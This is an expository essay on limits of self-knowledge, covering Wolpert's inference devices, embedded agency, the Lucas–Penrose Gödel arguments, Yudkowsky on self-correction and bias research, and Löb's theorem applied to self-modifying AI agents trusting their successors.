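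In quantum physics, alternatives can combine like overlapping waves, an effect called interference. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, applied his result to interference and found that a measuring apparatus cannot determine whether the joint state of itself and the object it measures includes it. The apparatus may systematically register a state with interference as one without it.

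### Wolpert: questions that defeat any device

Wolpert tried to prove limits on knowledge that assume almost nothing about physics or computers. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An "inference device" has a setup *X*, which includes how someone has configured it and which question it is to answer, and a conclusion *Y*, which is either +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Because the device is part of the universe, both depend on which history is the actual one. The device can infer a quantity Γ, such as tomorrow's temperature, if for every possible value *γ* there is a setup *x* such that

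in every history in which *X* = *x*, *Y* = +1 exactly when Γ = *γ*

Time does not appear in this definition, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

No device can infer its own conclusion, however much information it receives. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your conclusion 'no'?" If it concludes "yes", it is wrong because its conclusion is not "no". If it concludes "no", it is wrong because its conclusion is "no", and the correct answer was "yes". Ismael points out that other questions of this kind are impossible to get wrong. An oracle asked whether its answer will be "yes" is right whichever answer it gives.

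Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If they could, someone could set up the first device to answer whether the second outputs "yes", which guarantees that *Y*₁ = *Y*₂, and at the same time set up the second to answer whether the first outputs "no", which guarantees that *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁. Then *Y*₁ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible because *Y*₁ is either +1 or −1.

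The proofs would apply even to machines that could compute things no ordinary computer can. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, emphasises that they would also apply in a finite universe with no quantum effects or chaos. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". The limits are considerable, because for any given quantity, a device that infers it is mathematically possible, and Wolpert accepts that people are often interested only in particular quantities. A weather computer that cannot answer the question about its own conclusion may still be right about tomorrow's rain, and about other facts about itself, such as how hot its processor is.

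### Agents smaller than their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He is not part of the game, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. To model it in every detail, she would have to model herself in every detail, but, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." She therefore has to act without a complete model of the world.

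Their mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes. A program that is *ℓ* binary digits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so each extra digit halves the weight. AIXI rules out programs that conflict with its observations and uses the rest to choose the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could do all this, so AIXI is not itself one of the programs it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to two AIXI agents in the same world. Each is part of the other's surroundings, so neither considers the true description of its surroundings. Proofs of good performance that assume an agent does consider it no longer apply, even though AIXI has unlimited computing power.

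Emmy also faces a version of the contrarian problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road while the builders read each map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. No definite map can be correct, but a probabilistic forecast can be. Suppose a box reads a forecast of the colour it will flash. It flashes red if the forecast says green is more likely, flashes green if the forecast says red is more likely, and picks at random if the chances are equal. A forecast of 50% green is then correct. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano generalised this idea in 2015 with "reflective oracles", imaginary machines that answer questions about machines like themselves and randomise wherever a definite answer would refute itself. Agents that use these oracles can model one another without contradiction, but they need unlimited computing power, so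 Emmy could not be one.

Demski and Garrabrant distinguish having a correct model from knowing what follows from it. A realistic agent, much smaller than the world, could know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, which might take up little space, but work out their consequences only very roughly. In practice it would also need models that describe tables and chairs and leave out atoms. Demski and Garrabrant think nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how such an agent should reason or move between its models.

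### Too simple to understand itself

According to a well-known saying, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The saying is a claim about every possible brain. If *c* is the complexity of a brain and *u*(*c*) is the greatest complexity that such a brain can understand, the claim is that

*u*(*c*) < *c*, for every *c*

A brain cannot understand itself if understanding means having a separate counterpart in mind for each of its parts, but people do not understand anything large in that way. A mechanic can understand an engine without keeping track of its atoms. The better question is whether the brain has a description short enough for people to use.

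There is some reason to think that the general plan of the brain follows from rules much shorter than a list of its connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and would fit in less than a gigabyte of computer memory. With a suitable body and environment, it is enough to produce a brain with something like 100 trillion connections.

A system can be hard to understand even if its rules are short and it is much simpler than the observer. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986 and spent the following decades trying to work out how they produce the worm's behaviour. The worm's nervous system is much simpler than a human brain, so the difficulty cannot be that the biologists' brains are too simple. Like a programmer with the full text of a program, they had a description but still had to work out what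 it implied.

The saying also assumes that one brain has to do all the understanding. Neuroscientists write down their results, use computers and study other people's brains, so they can use the outside knowledge that Breuer's and Wolpert's proofs allow. They may still find no short description of the memories and habits that distinguish one adult from another. In that case they could understand how people in general choose a flat without being able to keep in mind everything that led Anna to choose hers.

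## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

For any program meant to predict every other program, someone can write a contrarian program that it gets wrong. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that a related result, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, shows that minds are not machines. "Goedel's theorem seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false," he wrote in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), using "Mechanism" for the view that minds can be explained as machines. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Nearly all logicians reject it, but *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, still lists it.

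### A sentence that is true if it has no proof

A formal system consists of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check whether a list of formulas is a proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for reasoning by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's first theorem implies that no consistent system that includes enough arithmetic is complete.

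To prove this for a system *F*, Gödel constructed a sentence about numbers that is true exactly when *F* does not prove it:

1. Give every formula, and every list of formulas, its own code number. "This list is a proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about two numbers, which *F* can express.
2. Some formulas have a blank in them, such as "__ is even". Filling the blank with the formula's own code number is a calculation that *F* can also express.
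3. Let *A* be the formula "*F* has no proof of what results from filling the blank in formula number __ with that same number".
4. Fill the blank in *A* with the code number of *A*, and call the result *G*. Then *G* means that *F* has no proof of what results from filling the blank in *A* with *A*'s number. But that result is *G*.

Programs that contain their own text use the same trick.

Suppose *F* proved *G*. The proof would have a code number, and *F* could prove by calculation that this number encodes a proof of *G*. *F* would then also prove that *G* has a proof. That statement is the negation of *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*, so *G* is true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption to show that *F* cannot prove the negation of *G* either. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

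The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside *F*. Let Con(*F*) be the sentence of arithmetic which means that no number is the code of a proof in *F* that 0 = 1. Then *F* proves

Con(*F*) → *G*

If *F* also proved Con(*F*), it would prove *G*, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because everything follows from a contradiction. A proof in *F* of Con(*F*), the statement that *F* is consistent, would therefore be no reason to trust *F*. A stronger system can often prove Con(*F*), but if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so proving that requires a still stronger system.

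### Lucas's challenge

Lucas's argument runs as follows:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system *F*.
2. A machine that matches my mind must be able to do arithmetic, and it must be consistent.
3. So there is a sentence *G* that it cannot produce as true.
4. I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. So I can do something that the machine cannot, and it does not match my mind.

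An engineer could add *G* to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding its own Gödel sentences by rule would have one that the rule missed. Alan Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to, comparing the dispute to a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. He granted that machines might surpass people in almost every other respect.

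### What Lucas can see

Hilary Putnam had already made the main objection in 1960, against a shorter version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* proves that too. Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), points out that the machine can carry out Gödel's argument about itself. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that it is consistent.

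Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that judges whether programs eventually stop and may answer "don't know". They give it a program that runs forever if the system answers "it stops" and otherwise stops at once. If the system never makes a false claim, it cannot answer "it stops", so the program does stop. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the system cannot give that answer. Because the human's proof depends on trusting the system to be accurate, Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish this trust from accuracy itself. They do not claim that people can do what no machine can.

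People have similar blind spots. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence meaning roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can agree that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This hardly shows that their minds are of a different kind from his.

Lucas knew that his argument required minds to be consistent, and he defended this assumption at length. He admitted that people contradict themselves, but argued that they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas any statement can be proved in an inconsistent formal system. He thought it "both proper and reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency", on informal grounds that no formal system could capture.

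This is a fair description of how people reason, but it is not enough for Lucas's argument, because people can try to remove contradictions and still miss some. Lucas himself noted that the common-sense theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent. Even if he knows that he is consistent, he must also know that *F* is consistent, and he may be given *F* only as an enormous program.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to know whether a system is consistent. The example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, added as an axiom. Logicians can restate the hypothesis as the claim that no number has a certain property that a computer can check. If the hypothesis were false, Peano arithmetic could prove that some number has the property, and the enlarged system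 would be inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system is consistent. So to know whether this system was consistent, Lucas would have had to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, which nobody knew in 2018.

A proof found with AI established the hypothesis in November 2026, so mathematicians can now say that this system is consistent. But the same reasoning applies to every claim of this form. Someone who could tell whether any given system was consistent could settle all such claims, which no computer can do. Anyone who assumes that people have this ability is therefore already assuming that they are not machines.

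### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

Benacerraf tried to build the best argument he could from Lucas's materials. Take some machine, and suppose that:

- I can prove that the machine's theorems include basic arithmetic;
- I can prove that I can prove everything the machine proves;
- the machine proves everything that follows logically from what I can prove.

Benacerraf grants that whatever I can prove is true, so what I can prove is consistent. The second assumption then lets me prove that the machine is consistent. The third implies that the machine can prove this too, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But I can prove everything it proves, so what I can prove is also inconsistent, which contradicts the first step.

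At least one of the three assumptions is therefore false. Lucas rejects the third, but one can just as well reject the second. Perhaps I am a machine whose program is too complicated for me to identify. Benacerraf adds that having the machine in front of me would not help if I could not see its program, since I need the program to construct its Gödel sentence. He concludes that if he is a machine, his nature prevents him from obeying Socrates' injunction to know himself.

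Lucas replied that his argument was a way to refute any particular machine a mechanist might put forward, not a direct proof that minds are more than machines. He later added that the mechanist should say whether the machine is consistent. An inconsistent machine is a poor model of a mind, and if the machine is consistent, Lucas can conclude that *G* is true. This works against someone who names a machine and says it is consistent, but not against someone who holds only that people are machines of some kind. Even in the first case, Lucas relies on being told that the machine is consistent, and a machine given the same information could reach the same conclusion.

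### Penrose: could the program be unknowable?

Penrose drew a more careful conclusion from Gödel's theorem, that mathematicians do not find truths by a procedure they could know to be sound. A procedure is sound if it proves only truths. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but thinks a supporter of artificial intelligence can accept it too, because people might use a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound.

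Penrose found that hard to believe. He thought that if *F* captured our reasoning, we would recognise its axioms as true and its rules as valid, since we would not rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers answered that a simulation of a brain would be a program that takes in a statement, runs for a long time and outputs "yes" or "no", not a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, imagines a program as long as the New York telephone book, and there would be nothing dubious about a mathematician failing to see that it was sound.

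In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) conceded that a sound but unknowable procedure is logically possible. He doubted that natural selection could have produced it, since it would have to handle mathematics far beyond anything our ancestors needed. This is a reasonable puzzle about evolution. Penrose's own answer is that selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, but someone who thinks this capacity is computational can give the same answer.

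### Penrose's second argument

Penrose had a newer argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which he complained that nearly all his critics had overlooked. It does not require anyone to inspect *F* and see that it is sound. In Chalmers's simplified version:

1. Suppose that *F* captures all my powers of reasoning, and that I know it does. For short, I know that "I am *F*".
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that *F* is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so *F* together with the statement "I am *F*" is sound as well. Call this larger system *F*′.
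3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I am *F* with the added knowledge that I am *F*, so I can prove only what *F*′ can.
6. This is a contradiction, so I was wrong to suppose that I am *F*.

Chalmers notes that this shows only that I cannot know that I am *F*. Penrose replied that he needed only to suppose that I am *F*, not to know it. Even on Chalmers's reading, the conclusion would be striking, because neuroscientists could never discover which program a person's brain runs.

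Chalmers thinks the fault is in the second step, where I claim to know that I am sound. He shows that this claim by itself leads to a contradiction, using an adaptation of Löb's theorem that Daryl McCullough suggested to him. Consider a sentence *S* that means "I do not believe *S*". If I believed *S*, I would also believe that I believed it, and so I would believe a contradiction. I can work this out, so if I am certain that I never believe contradictions, I conclude that I do not believe *S*. That is what *S* means, so I now believe *S*, and I have contradicted myself.

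This argument does not assume that I am a machine. Even a mind with powers beyond any computer would reach the same contradiction if it were certain of its own soundness and could reason about its beliefs in the ordinary way. Penrose therefore cannot attribute the contradiction to the assumption that I am *F*. Chalmers concludes that perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know it beyond doubt.

Penrose answered that the problem arises only if a mind's claims can be about anything. He limited his argument to claims that a particular computation never stops. The Gödel sentence of *F*′ is such a claim, but *S* is not. He imagined an oracle that announces only true claims of this kind and privately believes that it is always right, and he saw no contradiction in this.

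The oracle is not contradictory, but its belief in its own soundness plays no part in what it announces. Penrose's mathematician, however, uses a belief in their own soundness to reach the Gödel sentence. The mathematician's reasoning therefore has to cover statements such as "I am *F*" and "whatever I can prove is true", which are not about computations that never stop.

Logicians have since tried to state the argument exactly. According to Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, it seems to need a notion of truth that applies without restriction, even to sentences about truth. That notion produces the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true", so the premises would be inconsistent whether or not people are machines. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses a more careful theory of truth and finds the argument invalid.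 *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* presents a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature that the paper itself calls pathological.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think he had proved it. In a 1951 lecture he claimed only that at least one of two things is true. Either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could solve.

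Suppose that some machine proves exactly what the human mind can prove. If the mind proves only truths, the machine is consistent. The sentence that expresses the machine's consistency is then true, but the machine cannot prove it, so the human mind cannot prove it either.

Koellner puts this on an exact footing. He writes *K* for everything that an idealised human mind can prove, and he gives Lucas's side generous assumptions about it. *K* contains only truths and every truth of elementary logic, and whenever the ideal mind can prove something, it can also prove that it can. William Reinhardt showed that Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from assumptions of this sort. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also worked out which forms of mechanism the assumptions allow:

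| Claim | Do the assumptions allow it? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the ideal mind can prove | Yes |
| The ideal mind knows that some machine does so | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mind knows does so | No |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. A person can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. In the same way, an ideal mathematician could know that she was a machine without knowing which machine she was. Koellner suspects that this confusion misled people into thinking they had refuted mechanism. Since the assumptions allow the first claim, no argument from those assumptions alone can show that the mind is not a machine. Lucas and Penrose would need a further premise, and Koellner finds none in what they wrote.

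### Whether arithmetic can vouch for itself

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, denies that machines have the blind spot Lucas described. For any particular list of formulas, Peano arithmetic can prove that the list is not a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov describes a single procedure that produces all these proofs. It finds how complex the formulas in the list are and uses a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity. The axioms in the list are true by this definition and the rules of inference preserve truth, so the list cannot end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. Artemov argues that this is what the mathematician David Hilbert wanted when he called for proofs of consistency in the 1920s. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory.

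The separate proofs do not add up to a proof of the single sentence Con(*F*), so Gödel's theorem still stands, as both papers accept. Lucas's argument needs only one sentence that the machine cannot prove, so Artemov has not refuted it, though he has shown that a machine can check more about itself than Lucas supposed. Getting from "every case has a proof" to "every case is true" within Peano arithmetic would require assuming that what Peano arithmetic proves is true, which is the same kind of self-trust that Chalmers found contradictory in people.

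### Ideal mathematicians and real ones

The argument concerns what a mind could prove in principle. Anyone's actual output is finite, as Benacerraf says, so a machine could store it in a list. Koellner's ideal mind knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Penrose accepted the idealisation because he thought mathematicians can recognise their errors by an ideal standard they all share.

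Putnam objected that a program simulating real mathematicians would have to be able to withdraw earlier statements, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. Lucas had claimed that it does. Putnam is right if the program can withdraw any statement it makes, since the statements it never withdraws need not be the theorems of any formal system. But if it marks some statements as final, Gödel's theorem applies to those.

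Even if people could prove more than any computer, physics might still be able to explain human minds. Penrose concluded from his argument that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he looked for them in quantum gravity.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that computers can contribute to the hardest mathematics. Lucas did not think otherwise, and his argument would be no weaker if machines settled every famous conjecture. Each machine, if consistent, would still have a Gödel sentence that it could not prove. Lucas would still have to explain how he knew that the sentence was true.

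## Yudkowsky's claim that a mind can correct its own flaws

A mind that cannot prove its own consistency may still be able to find many of its own mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* (2007) that human brains can do this and mouse brains cannot. His example is an untied shoelace. Sunlight bounces off the shoelace and strikes the retina, and nerve impulses carry the information to the visual areas of the brain, which build a three-dimensional model of the scene. The argument, in steps:

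1. Seeing a shoelace is a physical process that leads from the shoelace to a belief about it.
2. People can learn how such processes work and which of them tend to produce true beliefs.
3. So people can learn where their own seeing and thinking goes wrong.
4. Someone who knows about an error can correct for it.

A mind can correct for a flaw without removing it. Two equal lines look unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. They still look unequal to people who have measured them, but those people no longer believe what they see. Yudkowsky compares the brain to a flawed lens that can see its own flaws, which makes it "not perfect, but far more powerful".

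Yudkowsky thinks the same method works on reasoning. He once asked people in an online chatroom whether they expected a nuclear war within 20 years. One man expected none for 100 years, and when Yudkowsky asked why, the man answered, "Pure hope." Hope explains the man's belief but isn't evidence for it, since people would hope just as much if the world were heading for war. Someone who notices this can adjust. Suppose Anna writes down her forecasts and finds that when she feels 90% sure of good news, it arrives only 60% of the time. She can then say 60% the next time she feels 90% sure of good news.

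### Reflection with a ruler

Reductionism supports the second step. If a belief about a shoelace comes from light, nerve impulses and computation in the brain, scientists can study how it goes wrong much as they would study a faulty camera. But the argument doesn't require a full reduction of the mind. Someone who has never heard of the visual cortex can use a ruler to discover that the two lines are equal, and a dualist can accept that brains distort what people see. Knowing the mechanism mainly helps to predict where else the errors will occur.

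Anna needed a written record to discover her optimism, because each forecast felt reasonable when she made it. Yudkowsky means this kind of reflection, and he describes science itself as reasoning about how to make beliefs match the world more reliably. In a passage that Bensinger quotes in *Minds*, he says people have a native ability to introspect, but the inner eye "sees blurrily, with systematic distortions", and people should use science to correct those distortions. The shoppers who misreported why they chose a pair of stockings are not a counterexample to his claim, because the psychologists who discovered that flaw have human minds too.

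The contrast with mice is less certain. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal let rats decline a test of how long a sound had lasted and take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead. The rats declined more often when the sound was hard to classify, as if they could tell they were unsure, although simpler kinds of learning might explain this. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that the lens may see only parts of itself and only some of its flaws. Neither point refutes Yudkowsky's argument, but the second raises the question of which flaws people miss.

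### Using the mind to check the mind

Another reader objected that people understand the world only by reasoning, so they cannot use their understanding of the world to justify their reasoning. "Where is the egg that was not born of a chicken?" he asked. Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity. *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification* (Sosna, 2021) describes it as traditionally a defect of arguments in which the justification for believing the premises depends on the truth of the conclusion.

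Yudkowsky took up the problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). His example is induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. He begins by admitting that evidence alone does not determine what to expect. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn and three are red. If she began by thinking that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, she should give the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. If she began by thinking that the urn held ten red balls and ten white ones, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven balls are red. There could even be creatures who expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening, and who would answer "Because it's never worked for us before!" if someone asked why they kept using a rule that always failed.

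Yudkowsky accepts that his own justification is also circular. He relies on induction because it has usually worked, and he can see how evolution might have produced brains that use it successfully. But he sees no alternative, since people can only examine their reasoning by using the reasoning they have. Even trusting a computer instead would be their own decision. He recommends examining every assumption as hard as possible and changing those that fail.

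He contrasts this with a sheet of paper that says everything written on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. If believing the sheet were a way to learn the mass of helium, people could discover facts about the universe without observing it. Nothing connects the sheet to any helium atom, whereas light connects a shoelace to a belief about it. He treats the argument that the Bible is the word of God because the Bible says so in a similar way. Any reason to doubt the Bible in general is also a reason to doubt its claim to be reliable.

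This does not answer a determined sceptic. The contrary creatures also approve of their rule by their own standards, and the reply that natural selection would have eliminated them relies on induction. Yudkowsky more or less concedes the point, since he does not expect to persuade "an ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness". In *My Kind of Reflection*, posted two days later, he writes that he has not formalised the difference between a reflective loop and circular logic. He adds that induction may help to answer whether induction works, but that "because induction works" would not explain why it does.

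The loops still differ in a useful way, because people who examine their own senses and reasoning sometimes find faults, which is how they discovered illusions, while the sheet of paper can never fail its own test. Self-examination is therefore worth something, though it will miss any error that affects the check in the same way as the original judgement, just as checking a thermometer against itself will not reveal that it reads two degrees too high.

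For this reason Yudkowsky does not treat consistency as evidence of truth. Five accurate maps of a city must agree, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it. He later applied the idea to machines that can rewrite themselves. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), he considers different designs for machines that would each choose to keep their own design. A machine of any of these designs would examine itself and approve, so it would never switch to another, and someone else would have to notice if its design was a mistake.

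### Seeing bias in everyone else

Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people think they are less biased than others. This flaw makes their other flaws hard to correct. The researchers described various biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming circumstances for failure, and asked people how far they themselves showed each one. Stanford students rated themselves as less biased than the average American and than their classmates, and airport travellers rated themselves as less biased than their fellow travellers.

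Any one of these people might have been right, but they cannot all be less biased than their own group's average. In a second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness. Most rated themselves better than average. They then read a description of this tendency and judged how accurate their ratings had been. Of those who had shown the bias, 63% said their ratings were accurate and another 13% said they had been too modest. So fewer than a quarter corrected themselves after reading an accurate description of the flaw.

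Pronin (2007) attributes people's belief that they are less biased than their peers partly to the weight they give to introspection. They look for bias in their own thoughts, find none because biases mostly operate unconsciously, and conclude that they are being fair, but they judge other people by what they do. In another 2007 study, Pronin and Matthew Kugler had some participants read about how unconscious processes affect judgement, and these participants stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers. Learning that introspection is unreliable corrected the mistake in this case, as Yudkowsky would predict.

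Intelligence does not seem to help people see their own biases. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested 482 students on seven biases, most of them classic errors of reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They compared the size of each student's blind spot with two measures of ability, including scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and two measures of thinking style, such as open-mindedness. Of the 28 correlations, 24 were positive, though mostly small. They should have been negative if clever or open-minded people saw themselves more accurately. The students with no blind spot were also no better at avoiding the biases. Admitting that one is probably biased is therefore only a first step, because a person also has to know which way the bias skews their judgment and what to do about it.

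If people see bias more easily in others than in themselves, they can ask others to check them for it. An internal auditor at a large bank made this point in a 2026 reply to Yudkowsky's essay. Banks employ auditors who are independent of the business they examine and have different biases from its staff, rather than relying on the staff to check themselves. This adds to Yudkowsky's argument more than it contradicts it, since a scientist who learns about her biases from other people's experiments is already using outside observers. The auditor also warned against having one language model judge another's output, because both may have picked up the same errors in training.

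### Training that reduced bias

Early attempts to train people out of their biases mostly failed. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which a single training session reduced people's biases. Some participants watched a video that explained several biases and how to avoid them. Others played a detective game in which they made decisions that tended to bring out the biases, got feedback on how biased they had been, and practised doing better. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence for what one already believes) and the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The second covered three other biases, including being swayed by irrelevant numbers.

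The researchers measured bias with questionnaires before the training, immediately afterwards and at least two months later. The table gives the smaller of the two experiments' reductions in overall bias.

| Training | Immediately afterwards | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 19% |

Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not covered. These results might still have depended on participants knowing that they were being tested for bias. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this by giving 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without telling them that it had anything to do with bias. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior option, which looked right to people who sought only confirming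 evidence.

These results support Yudkowsky's claim, but most of the bias remained, and the people who most needed help were harder to help. In *Bias blind spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues introduced a scale that has people rate themselves and the average American from 1 to 7 on 14 biases, and takes the average difference as the size of their blind spot. The researchers found that people with a larger blind spot took less notice of advice and benefited less from training against a different bias.

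Psychologists found the biases in these experiments by comparing groups of people, and the players learned about their own biases from a computer that kept score, so nobody discovered a bias through introspection.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky writes that all his philosophy of reflection came from trying to work out how to build an AI that applies its principles of reasoning to itself while rewriting its own program. Besides a list of known errors, such an AI might seek a guarantee that whatever it goes on to prove will be true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a consistent formal system cannot prove this about itself.

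Löb's proof resembles an old paradox. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, Anna owns a castle." Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Anna owns a castle. This shows that if the sentence is true, Anna owns a castle. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Anna owns a castle. Löb replaced "is true" with "has a proof", which arithmetic can express, and similar reasoning then gave him a theorem instead of a paradox.

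Let *F* be a formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and let □*P* be the sentence of arithmetic which means that *F* proves *P*. Löb's theorem is that

if *F* proves □*P* → *P*, then *F* proves *P*

To prove it, suppose that *F* proves □*P* → *P*. Gödel's method yields a sentence *L* which means "if *F* proves *L*, then *P*".

1. If *F* proves *L*, then it can check that proof, so it also proves □*L*.
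2. *L* and □*L* together imply *P*. So if *F* proves *L*, it proves *P*. *F* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. We supposed that *F* proves □*P* → *P*, so it also proves □*L* → *P*.
4. That is what *L* means, so *F* proves *L*.
5. *F* therefore proves □*L* and, by step 3, *P*.

So *F* can prove "if *F* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. If *P* is an unsettled conjecture that *F* cannot prove, then *F* also cannot prove that a proof of *P* in *F* would be correct. When *P* is 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second theorem, because "if *F* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that *F* is consistent.

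The difficulty extends beyond machines that do arithmetic. Logicians usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that its beliefs are consistent, and that the agent knows what it knows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics based on these assumptions become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two weaker ones that avoid the problem.

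### Whether to trust a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what Löb's theorem means for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. Call the agent A and the successor B. A acts only when it can prove in *F* that its action is safe, and it designs B to follow the same rule. It would like to reason as follows:

1. B will take an action only if *F* proves that the action is safe.
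2. If *F* proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action B takes will be safe.

A can verify the first step by inspecting B's design. The second step has the form □*P* → *P*, where *P* is the statement that a particular action is safe, and A must prove this for every action B might take. By Löb's theorem, *F* can prove all of these only if it already proves that every such action is safe, including harmful ones such as poisoning a reservoir. So if *F* is a useful guide to safety, A cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as A does.

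A could avoid the problem by predicting everything B would do and checking each action. But then A would gain little from building a cleverer successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required A to judge B by its general design, and called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, points out that the same problem arises when a machine considers rewriting its own program, since it cannot affirm even the reasoning it used before the change.

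The theorem rules out only a general guarantee. A can still find a faulty line in its own program, or check any proof that B shows it. Yudkowsky's claim is that people can correct their flaws one at a time, and no theorem contradicts that. But a person who works this way can never certify her judgement as a whole, and an agent that refuses to act without a proof needs something close to such a certificate.

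### Successors with less to prove

Giving each successor weaker axioms avoids the problem, but only for finitely many generations. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so A might use a system that can prove B's sound, and B might use one that can prove its own successor's sound. Each generation can then prove less than the last, until one can no longer prove its successor's system sound. Starting from an infinitely strong system does not help. Mathematicians measure such strengths with ordinals, which include infinite numbers, and any descending series of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

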